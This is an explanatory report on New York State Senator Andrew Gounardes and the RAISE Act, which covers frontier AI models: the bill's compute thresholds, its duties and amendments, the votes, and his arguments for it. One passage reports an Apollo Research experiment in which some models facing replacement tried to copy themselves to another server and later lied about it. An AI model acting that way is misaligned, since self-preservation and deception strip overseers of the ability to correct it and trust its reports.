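# Andrew Gounardes and New York's RAISE Act on Frontier AI Safety

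## Who is Andrew Gounardes, and why did he take up AI safety?

Andrew Gounardes is a Democratic member of the New York State Senate and the Senate sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act applies to the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and requires the largest of them to publish plans for preventing severe harm and report serious incidents to the state. Alex Bores sponsored it in the State Assembly. Both houses passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

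Gounardes represents the 26th Senate District, which runs through western Brooklyn from Bay Ridge and Dyker Heights through Sunset Park, Red Hook and Park Slope to Brooklyn Heights and Dumbo. He was born in 1985 and grew up in a Greek American family in Bay Ridge. His recorded background is in law and public service, and none of it involves computing. Ballotpedia's *Andrew S. Gounardes* lists a political science degree from Hunter College in 2006 and a law degree from George Washington University in 2010. According to the New York State Senate's *About Andrew Gounardes*, he started out as an aide to City Councilman Vincent Gentile before spending five years as counsel to Eric Adams, then Brooklyn's borough president. He also served as a trustee of the pension fund for New York City's employees, and after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 he co-founded a local relief group, Bay Ridge Cares.

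He first ran for the Senate in 2012 and lost to the Republican incumbent, Marty Golden. In 2018 he beat Golden by 51 percent to 49. Redistricting then moved him from the 22nd District to the 26th, which is far more Democratic. He won there in 2022 with about 79 percent of the vote, according to the near-complete count in the Brooklyn Reporter's *Gounardes beats Fox in new Senate district* (2022), and did about as well in 2024. In November 2026 he faced a Republican, Tom Stanten. No incumbent Democrat in either house lost to a challenger, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York State 2026 Election Update* (2026), so Gounardes keeps his seat for the term that begins on the day the RAISE Act takes effect. Democrats also regained a two-thirds majority in the Senate, where they had been one seat short, and kept theirs in the Assembly. The legislature needs two thirds of each house to override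 a governor's veto.

Gounardes held a safe seat, so opponents of AI regulation had little hope of unseating him. They instead spent money against Bores, who ran for Congress in 2026.

Gounardes chairs the Senate's Committee on Budget and Revenue, which deals mainly with taxes. The post gives him standing in budget negotiations but no special responsibility for technology. He may not hold it in 2027, because Senate rules limit chairs to eight consecutive years, according to Greenberg Traurig, and he has chaired one committee or another since he arrived in 2019. If the Senate counts those years together, he has reached the limit.

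### The children's online safety laws of 2024

Gounardes came to AI by way of social media. In 2024 he carried two bills through the Senate, and Hochul signed both that June.

The SAFE (Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation) for Kids Act bars social media platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to users under 18 without a parent's consent. In these feeds, an algorithm chooses posts based on what the company knows about the user. The act also bars notifications about the feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. Minors can still read posts from accounts they follow, in an order such as newest first. The companion law, the New York Child Data Protection Act, allows websites and apps to collect or sell the personal data of users under 18 only if the data is strictly necessary for a purpose the law permits, or with informed consent, which must come from a parent for children under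 13.

Technology trade groups fought the bills. NetChoice, an association whose members include Meta and Google, argued that the rules on feeds violated the First Amendment because arranging posts is a form of publishing. It also objected that a site cannot treat minors differently without checking everyone's age, so a law meant to protect privacy would push sites to collect more personal information. The second objection is serious, and the legislature did not settle it, leaving the methods of age verification to the state attorney general. The attorney general had to write detailed rules before the SAFE for Kids Act could bind anyone. The final rules came out only in late July 2026, two years after the signing, and the act's restrictions begin 180 days after that. By the time the RAISE Act's own start date approached, Gounardes had therefore already seen rulemaking delay a law he had worked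 on.

When the rules appeared, Gounardes told a television interviewer that the apps are "designed to be like heat-seeking missiles to prey on young users' vulnerabilities" (Office of Senator Gounardes, *Senator Gounardes in the News*). In the same collection, he welcomes Meta's August 2026 settlement, worth up to $17.1 billion, over claims that its platforms endangered children, and calls it long overdue.

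A later bill, the FOCUS Act, shows his method more clearly. Introduced in August 2026, it would limit screens in classrooms and require makers of educational software to register with the attorney general before they offer products to school districts. To win approval, a company would have to produce at least one independent study showing that its product improves students' results, which puts the burden of proof on the seller before the sale. The RAISE Act rests on a similar idea but requires a safety plan instead of a study. The SAFE for Kids Act differs somewhat because it leaves the final decision to parents. Parents can't usefully consent to the risk that a stranger will use an AI model to help build a weapon, so the RAISE Act puts its duties on the developer alone.

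Gounardes's work on AI safety clearly continues his interest in internet safety, though this doesn't prove his motive. After his re-election in 2024, he named "a safer internet for all" among his priorities in a statement published in the Brooklyn Eagle's *Gounardes defeats LaBella for Assembly* (the race was for the Senate). He introduced the RAISE Act four months later. On the day it passed, he compared it with the precautions people expect of any company with a potentially dangerous product, as Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*.

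### Frontier models and how to pick them out

The RAISE Act concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In early 2025 these were the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single frontier model can write software, summarize medical papers and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer cannot list in advance everything that users will get it to do. Laws like New York's respond to the worry that some future model will be good enough at biology or hacking to help a malicious person cause mass harm, or will take harmful actions on its own.

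A law must specify which models it covers, and "most capable" is too vague for a statute. Legislators have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, chiefly additions and multiplications, used to train a model. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

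An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a large cluster achieves 40 percent of that in practice, reaching 10^26 operations takes roughly 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 25,000 chips running for nearly four months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A threshold in operations and a threshold of $100 million in computing costs therefore cover much the same companies and exclude nearly every start-up and university.

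Compute has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training starts and so know whether the law applies, whereas tests of what a model can do must wait until the model exists. Compute also tracks ability fairly well. Researchers found that models improve predictably as developers increase compute along with data and model size. The test also had a precedent in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25, above which it presumes that general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

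The weakness of a compute threshold is that it doesn't measure danger directly. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a developer can train a small model cheaply on the outputs of a large one. Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it answers a question, which doesn't add to the training total. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost less than $6 million in chip time. That figure left out research and earlier experiments, and V3 did not lead the field, but it was close enough to the leaders to suggest that a fixed threshold would become outdated.

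### What the companies had already promised

The idea of a written safety plan came from the developers. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The documents differ in detail, but in each the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the company's threshold, the company promises stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the parameters that make up the model) or a delayed release.

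At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks of this type before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around that deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI published a draft. When Gounardes and Bores introduced their bill, most of the companies it would cover had a document similar to the one it would require.

Yet each company set its own danger thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could rewrite its framework whenever it liked. No one could fine a company for ignoring its framework. Companies also fell short in small ways. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 but published a summary of its safety tests only some weeks later. Supporters of a law wanted to fix these weaknesses. Opponents could answer that the voluntary system was working and still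 improving, and that a statute would lock in methods that researchers were revising every few months.

### From SB 1047 to the New York bill

California tried to regulate frontier AI first, with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Meta, Google and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost and ignored how people used them, so it would exempt a small model used in a hospital or power grid but cover a large one doing harmless work. Critics also said such laws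 would harm innovation, Crouse recounts. New York's sponsors left out the shutdown requirement, which developers of openly downloadable models had said they could not meet, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But they kept the size test that Newsom had criticized. Their bill's $100 million threshold mirrors SB 1047, as the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, pointed out in its *AI Safety Newsletter #57*. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill built around transparency, which Newsom signed that September. SB 53 later became the model for New York's final law.

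Bores, who represents part of Manhattan's East Side, had the technical background that Gounardes lacked. He holds a master's degree in computer science and worked as an engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir before he won his Assembly seat in 2022. By the start of 2025 he was drafting a bill that would revive parts of SB 1047. A New York bill needs a sponsor in each house, and Gounardes was a natural partner in the Senate because he had recently worked on two contested technology laws. Encode, a youth-founded advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, also supported the New York effort.

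The Assembly version, A6453, came first, in early March 2025, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S6953, on 27 March. On 12 May, Gounardes and Bores (2025) responded to a plan by Republicans in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, they cited the RAISE Act as proof that a state could protect its residents and still have "a thriving AI industry". The legislature passed the bill on 12 June.

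## What would the bill passed in June 2025 have required?

Both houses passed the B print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Definitions fill more than half of its five pages. They determined which companies the bill covered and how large a disaster those companies had to guard against. The amendment of March 2026 repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one, as the New York State Senate's copy of the amendment shows.

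### Which models and companies the bill covered

A model counted as a frontier model if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The summary on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 joins the two conditions with "or", a definition that would have covered more models.

The developer would have calculated the computing cost of training a model itself, using average published prices for renting cloud computing in the United States when training began. Even a company that owned its chips would have used these rental prices. The total would have included only the final training run, not failed runs or earlier experiments.

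The cost condition would have mattered more as chips became cheaper. If the rental price fell from $2 per chip-hour to below about $1.44, the $140 million run described earlier would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer have covered the model. A reader of *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause commentary by the AI blogger Zvi, spotted this loophole within days of the vote.

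The second way to qualify was through distillation, a method of making a small model nearly as good as a large one. The developer gives a large model, called the teacher, many questions and trains a smaller model, the student, to produce the same answers. A developer that controls the teacher can also record the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. This teaches the student more than the finished answer would, because it shows which alternatives were nearly as likely. The student has fewer parameters and costs less to run, and its own training may use far fewer than 10^26 operations.

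The bill also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, provided the distilled model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the original. The bill set no test for similarity.

The duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company that trained a large model from scratch already met the spending condition, since one such model cost more than $100 million, so the condition mattered only for companies that just distilled. A firm that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's frontier model would have made a frontier model but owed nothing until its total spending on such models passed $100 million. The distillation clause mainly stopped the biggest companies from escaping the law by releasing smaller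 versions of their models, and did little about low-cost imitators.

MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the bill's targets. Not all of them had clearly qualified by June 2025. Using estimates from the research group Epoch, Zvi concluded in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model above 10^26 operations. The other companies were likely to pass that level with their next generation of models.

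Universities were exempt for academic research. If a developer sold all its rights in a model, the duties passed to the buyer. The bill applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it could cover a Californian company with no New York office.

### What counted as critical harm

Nearly every duty depended on the concept of critical harm. The bill defined this as a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion in financial or property damage. A large developer also had to have caused the disaster, or materially helped to bring it about, by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. Storage mattered because a thief might steal an unreleased model.

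The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model's own conduct. In the second case, the model had to act with "no meaningful human intervention" and do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the crime had to be one that requires proof of intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

The definition of critical harm left out a good deal. If a criminal gang had used a frontier model to write malicious software, broken into a chain of hospitals and done $2 billion of damage, that would not have been critical harm, because people directed the attack and it involved no weapon of the listed types. The same attack would have counted if an AI agent had carried it out on its own. Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) gave cyberattacks as an example of the threats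 for which developers would be liable, but this is true only of attacks that a model carries out by itself. The definition also excluded job losses, discrimination and political disinformation, however large their effects.

Under another exclusion, harm inflicted by a person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through different design, security or safety measures. For example, a terrorist might kill 200 people with a nerve agent after asking a model for help. If the model only repeated what was in a standard textbook, the developer could argue that its activities were not a substantial factor. It could also argue that such an attack was a possible but not a probable consequence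 of releasing the model. Developers could make that second argument in almost any case of misuse, since most users are harmless.

### What a large developer had to do

Most of the duties applied before the developer deployed a frontier model. Deployment included the company's own use of the model as well as giving outsiders access to it, though Zvi took it to mean only outside access. The exceptions were training or developing the model, testing it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. A company that used an unreleased model to answer customer complaints would have deployed it.

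The developer first had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, along with cybersecurity good enough to deal with sophisticated attackers. It also had to name the senior staff responsible for compliance.

The longest requirement was that the protocol explain in detail how the developer would test whether people could misuse or modify the model, combine it with other software, or use it to build another frontier model. The explanation also had to cover testing whether the model could escape the control of its developer or user, and whether running it with more computing power would make it more dangerous. That last item partly made up for the compute threshold, which counted only the computing power used in training.

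The bill would have required the developer to publish the protocol and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The developer could have blacked out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information or the privacy of employees and customers. If either office asked for the fuller version, the developer could have withheld only what federal law required it to withhold. It would also have had to keep a complete copy, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterward.

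The developer had to keep records of its tests and results for the same period, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the testing procedure, but did not have to publish them.

The developer would have had to review the protocol every year to account for changes in its models and in industry practice. If it made material changes to the protocol, it would have had to publish the new version.

The developer also had to report safety incidents to both state offices. Actual critical harm always counted. Four other kinds of event counted if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

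- a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested
- the theft, leak, malicious use or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model

The duty to report incidents did not depend on deployment, so a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if it had never released the model. It probably would not have had to report an employee who borrowed a colleague's password to try a model. The developer would have had 72 hours to report after learning of an incident, or after learning enough to reasonably believe one had happened. The report would have needed only the date, the reason the event qualified and a short description. Zvi showed that two sentences could be enough, and he compared the deadline with the usual one for reporting cybersecurity breaches. The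 bill did not require anyone to publish the reports.

Finally, the developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place against any unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. Gounardes's statement that day, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), presented the bill as a requirement to have a safety plan, but the ban on deployment went well beyond that. The text did not leave the judgment of risk to the developer, although MultiState describes the ban as applying to a model that the developer itself judges too risky. The attorney general could have asked a court to find that the developer had judged wrongly. The bill never defined "unreasonable", which gave opponents an obvious point to criticize. Courts routinely apply reasonableness tests in negligence cases, but usually after an accident, and here a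 judge would have had to assess a disaster that had not happened.

The bill would have barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents they produced under it.

### Penalties and enforcement

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. Penalties depended on severity, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. A court could also order a company to change its conduct. Because the duties applied before any harm occurred, the attorney general could sue over an inadequate protocol alone.

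The bill gave private citizens no right to sue over a violation, and its penalties did not rise with the damage. A developer whose model contributed to a $5 billion loss would have faced the same maximum as one that failed to publish its protocol. Victims could still have sued under ordinary negligence or product liability law, because the bill left other laws in place. The developer could have argued that someone else was responsible for the harm.

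The bill was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. If this version had stood, the duties would have begun on 19 March 2026, counting from Hochul's signature.

### An example: a $150 million model and a $6 million copy

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations, then spends $6 million distilling a smaller model that performs about as well. Under the bill, both would be frontier models. The company, with total spending of $156 million, would be a large developer and would have separate obligations for each model.

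| Duty | $150 million model | $6 million distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Needed before deployment | Also needed before deployment; one document could serve both if its tests cover each |
| Test records | Keep while deployed, plus five years | Keep on a separate timetable, set by this model's own deployment |
| Yearly review | Yes | Yes, possibly in the same review |
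| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, even before release | Yes, even before release |
| Safeguards and the ban on unreasonable risk | Depends on this model's risk | Depends on this model's own risk, so the company might release one and hold back the other |

Small changes to these facts would change the outcome. If the distillation cost $4 million, the smaller model would not be a frontier model, and none of these duties would apply to it, however capable it was. If a start-up with no other frontier spending did the $6 million distillation, it would have no duties under the bill. And if the original model took only 9 × 10^25 operations, neither model would qualify as a frontier model, even though the original cost $150 million.

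The company might also keep the large model private and use it only to train the smaller one. It isn't clear whether that would count as deployment. The exception for development covered work on "the frontier model" itself and, read literally, did not extend to using one model to develop another.

### How the bill changed between March and June

New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time a sponsor amends and reprints it. The first print appeared on 27 March 2025. The A print followed on 3 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 6953* (2025), and the B print on 9 June, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). The first print had the same title as the later one, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), but was considerably stricter.

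| Subject | First print, 27 March | B print, 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Whistleblower protection | A separate section | None |
| Companies about to become large developers | Had to publish a basic protocol before training | No duty before training |
| Maximum penalty | 5 percent of total training compute cost, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million |
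| Model acting on its own | "Limited" human intervention | "No meaningful" human intervention |
| Harm by another person | Counted if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counted only under the three conditions described above |
| Distilled models | No minimum cost | More than $5 million |

The change in penalties helped developers whose total compute cost was above $200 million, the point at which the two formulas give the same maximum. Below that, the fixed amounts in the June version are higher. The company in the example would have faced at most $7.8 million for a first violation under the March formula and $10 million under the June one. A company that had spent $1 billion would have seen its maximum fall from $50 million to $10 million. The B print also dropped a rule in the first print that let courts disregard corporate structures a company had set up to avoid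 liability.

Some amendments strengthened the bill. The B print added the homeland security division to the recipients of protocols and incident reports. It also extended the required testing to models that evade control and models that run on extra computing power.

The bill that passed, known as the B print, did not require third-party audits, and the word "audit" appears nowhere in it. Several accounts say that it did require them. A report by ASIS, an association of security professionals, says that a qualified third party would have to review the safety plans, and a June 2025 legal commentary in the National Law Review (2025) advised developers to start identifying auditors. Both claims fit the first print, under which an independent auditor would have examined unredacted documents every year, listed any violations and signed a report for publication.

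The mistake was easy to make. One reader of Zvi's commentary quoted an outdated definition, and another noted that the Senate website's link for downloading the full bill led to the first version. In an interview for Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), twelve days after the vote, Bores openly discussed how the amendments had cut the bill back.

The whistleblower section disappeared too. It would have barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who warned the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. It would have covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, and courts could have awarded up to $10,000 to each employee who suffered retaliation. New York already had a general whistleblower statute, section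 740 of the Labor Law, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees therefore kept some protection, but the general law usually expects them to try raising the problem with their employer first.

With both provisions gone, the state would have depended heavily on what the companies told it. The attorney general could demand a protocol and sue over a false statement, but no outsider would have routinely checked whether a company followed its own plan.

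### The votes

The Senate passed the bill on 12 June by 58 votes to 1. The official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), shows no debate. Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, cast the only vote against the bill and gave no reason on the floor. Two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, had co-sponsored it.

In a brief speech explaining his vote, Gounardes told colleagues that he was talking about the most expensive technology at the highest level of computing power, not chatbots such as ChatGPT. The distinction was less sharp than he made it sound, because the bill was aimed at the models behind popular chatbots. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive had asked for government help with a "pull-the-plug contingency plan" and that the RAISE Act gave the industry's leaders what they wanted. But the sponsors had left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement,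 and the closest provision in their bill was the duty to test whether a model could escape its developer's control.

Another of his AI bills met more resistance that day. The Stop Deep Fakes Act would have required AI tools to attach information about origin to the images, audio and video they generate. Mark Walczyk, a Republican, questioned him at length about whether it would discourage AI businesses from coming to New York, then cast the only vote against it. Walczyk had voted for the RAISE Act, although its possible penalties were hundreds of times larger.

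The Assembly substituted the Senate's text for its own matching version, as Plural Policy's *A 6453* (2025) records, and passed it the same day by 119 votes to 22. By Zvi's count, all 95 Democrats who voted supported it, while Republicans split 24 to 22. Some opponents complained that the legislature had rushed the bill. Legislators had known of the proposal for about three months but had the final wording for only three days, roughly the minimum the state constitution allows without special permission from the governor.

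Both majorities exceeded the two thirds needed to override a veto, though New York's legislature rarely tries to override one. The legislature did not send the bill to Hochul until 9 December, ten days before she signed it.

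## What is Gounardes's case for regulating frontier AI?

Gounardes argued for the RAISE Act mostly in writing, usually in joint statements with Bores. Until the vote on 12 June 2025, he was trying to persuade legislators and the public. After that he needed only Hochul's signature, and he and Bores began responding to events in the news, such as a remark by a technology executive or a new law in another state, and presenting each one as a reason for her to sign.

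Gounardes's argument changed little. He said frontier models could soon help people cause mass harm. Their developers admitted this and had promised to write safety plans, but he thought competition would tempt them to break their promises unless the law made those promises binding.

### The dangers he named

Gounardes made his fullest case in May 2025 in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, an article he wrote with Bores for City & State, a magazine about New York politics. They wrote that AI in the wrong hands "poses existential risks to humanity" and insisted that this was not hyperbole. A month later, the background notes to Gounardes's press release on the Senate vote included nearly the same sentence but described the risks as "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" matches the bill better, because the bill's threshold for critical harm fell far short of human extinction and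 the article had not explained how AI might threaten humanity's survival. In later statements, he mostly refers to "severe risks".

He gave the most detail about crimes that people might commit with AI's help. The article listed cyberattacks, biological weapons and severe financial harm to consumers and companies. In his speech to the Senate in Albany on 12 June, he added chemical weapons. The bill also covered models that act on their own, but he usually described that danger by quoting others. For example, he quoted the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from around the world, on "society losing control over general-purpose AI".

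The article also described an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Apollo gave models a goal to pursue above all else, then let them find documents suggesting that their developer planned to replace them. Some models tried to copy themselves to another server and later lied about it. Bores and Gounardes said that this was a laboratory experiment but did not mention that the copying attempts were rare.

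They also cited misuse that had already happened, but none of their examples would have counted as critical harm under the bill, because people directed the misuse and it involved no weapons. OpenAI had found people using its models to work on a tool for monitoring social media posts for the Chinese authorities, and scammers, probably in Cambodia, using them to write to victims. The "global cybercrime network" in the article was a group that sold stolen access to Microsoft's AI services, which customers used to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The examples show that criminals find AI useful, but they are little evidence of whether it could help someone kill hundreds of people.

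Gounardes sometimes described a broader problem than his bill addressed. In their 12 May statement against a federal ban on state AI laws, he and Bores warned that AI systems can "fail, discriminate, manipulate", but the RAISE Act did not cover discrimination.

### A car without brakes

On the day the Senate voted, Gounardes asked, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" That November, TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025) quoted him similarly asking whether "we" would let automakers sell a car with no brakes.

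The second version is better because brakes protect people in the street as well as those in the car, while a seatbelt protects only the person wearing it. The bill was mainly about protecting people who may never have used the AI model, such as the victims of a nerve agent it helped to make. The question about a child in a car suits his 2024 social media laws, which protect the people who use the product.

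The comparison supports his basic principle that a company selling a dangerous product should deal with foreseeable dangers before the sale. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government does not approve each model before it goes on sale. The RAISE Act would likewise have left developers to write their own safety plans.

But a carmaker has a standard to certify its cars against. In a federal crash test, a car carrying dummies hits a barrier at a set speed, and sensors measure the forces on the head and chest, which must stay below legal limits. Frontier AI has no equivalent test. Developers ask a model questions about biology, compare its answers with those of experts and hire specialists to probe it, but researchers disagree about how much a model that scores well would help a real attacker.

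Car safety rules came after many deadly accidents. About 50,000 Americans died on the roads in 1966, the year Congress passed the main federal law on vehicle safety. When Gounardes compared AI with cars, nobody had linked a frontier model to a mass-casualty attack. New York could not tell AI companies which safety measures to use, so the bill required them to describe their own and explain how they tested them.

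A frontier model also differs from a car in having thousands of purposes rather than one main one. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, therefore wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as health care decisions, according to WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025).

Gounardes had himself pointed out another difference a month earlier. AI is "not a static product", he and Bores wrote on 12 May, and nobody can declare it safe and then stop watching it. Unlike a car's brakes, a model can gain new abilities after its release, when its developer updates it or a user connects it to other software. This is a good reason for the bill's yearly review, and the comparison with cars leaves it out.

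Federal rules for chemical plants are a closer precedent. A facility that holds more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances must write a plan, estimate the effects of a worst-case release and list its past accidents. The RAISE Act similarly used computing power as a rough sign of danger that triggers a duty to plan.

Cars also have a regulator that writes and revises the standards. In May 2025, Bores and Gounardes presented it as a strength of the bill that it would not "establish a new regulatory entity". In his December statement on the signing, Gounardes praised the law for creating a dedicated office to enforce it (*Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, New York State Senate website, 2025). His later position fits the comparison with cars better.

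### What the companies had admitted

Gounardes's most persuasive evidence came from the AI companies themselves, which have an interest in making their products look safe. However, their warnings about a model's power can also serve as advertising for the model.

Gounardes relied most on OpenAI, which had found that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. Both statements come from OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 and o4-mini models, and he quoted them accurately. He left out OpenAI's conclusion that neither model had reached its "High" threshold for biological risk, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help. In reports on earlier models, OpenAI had also called the help to experts a limited risk, because they already knew much of what they needed.

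In his speech on 12 June, Gounardes went further, telling colleagues that the technology was "right now" fully capable of creating chemical and biological weapons, according to the New York State Senate's transcript. OpenAI had not said this. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make such weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Gounardes was right that the companies were becoming more worried, but he presented a possibility they could not rule out as an established fact.

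In the City & State article, Bores and Gounardes wrote that one model had produced plans for biological weapons that evaluators rated better than those of experts with doctorates 72 percent of the time, a figure they took from the International AI Safety Report. The evaluators were comparing written answers. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a comparison of documents can't measure how far a model makes up for a lack of them.

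In his Senate speech, Gounardes also relied on a New York Times article that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a week earlier. Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and called for a national rule requiring developers to disclose how they test their models and limit the dangers. His position supports the part of the RAISE Act about publishing a protocol, but it isn't an endorsement of the bill. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that another Anthropic founder, Jack Clark, said he had "some concerns" about the bill, including unclear definitions.

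Gounardes also treated Sam Altman's warnings about AI as an argument for the bill. On 22 July 2025, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that the ability of AI models to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world was not taking his company's warnings seriously. Nine days later, Gounardes and Bores replied in a joint statement, *Sam Altman is Right* (Gounardes, 2025), that they did take the threat seriously and had written the bill for that reason. They said that Altman and other AI leaders "are making the case for us".

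Altman had argued that the danger was real, but not for a state law. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* that Altman and three other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach at a Senate hearing in Washington on 8 May. Altman told the senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release, according to Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. In 2023 he had proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI systems. The RAISE Act did not require approval before release, so his objection at the hearing does not apply to it directly. But Gounardes used Altman's warning without mentioning that Altman had turned against strict regulation.

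### Promises and the European code

Gounardes argued that the bill required little beyond what the leading companies had already promised. In November 2025, TechRepublic quoted Bores saying that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". Bores's claim was closer to the truth than the bill's ban on unreasonably risky deployment might suggest, because companies had promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Under the bill, however, a judge could have overruled a company's own view of how much risk was acceptable.

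The European Union's code of practice gave him better evidence that companies could operate under such rules. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025 to show them how to comply. Under the code's safety chapter, which covers only the most powerful models, developers write a safety framework, assess each model before release and report serious incidents. In most cases they must also let independent outsiders evaluate the model, which New York's bill did not require.

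Gounardes and Bores responded on 21 August with a statement on the New York State Senate's website, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025). Opponents had told them that safeguards were bad for business or impossible for advanced developers to follow. They argued that this was "always a lie", since Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had now signed the code.

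Most of the signatories were too small for the RAISE Act to cover, but four of the five companies that MultiState listed as the bill's targets signed the code's safety chapter, the part that most resembles the bill. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act itself, but it had made its own safety promises in Seoul. This makes it hard to argue that the largest developers could not write a safety plan and report incidents.

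The signatures are weaker evidence against the complaint that such rules are bad for business, because companies had to obey the AI Act whether or not they signed. Its duties began on 2 August 2025, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue once enforcement started a year later. Signing was voluntary, but a company that refused had to show in some other way that it was complying. Signing was easier, and a company could do it while believing that Europe had made a mistake. Signatories had also agreed to hold back a model if its risks were unacceptable, but by criteria that they wrote themselves, as in Seoul.

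Gounardes next argued from California's example. On 29 September, the day Newsom signed SB 53, he and Bores said that the new law proved safeguards on advanced AI to be "both necessary and possible". In their statement on the New York State Senate's website, *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (2025), they told Hochul that it was now New York's turn. The signing showed that a governor who had vetoed a stricter bill, in a state with far more AI companies than New York, would accept a law requiring safety plans. It could not prove that the rules worked, since they did not take effect until January 2026. Gounardes and Bores said that the two measures did the same "simple, crucial thing", but SB 53 contained no ban on deploying risky models, and Hochul could reasonably have concluded that she should sign something more like California's law.

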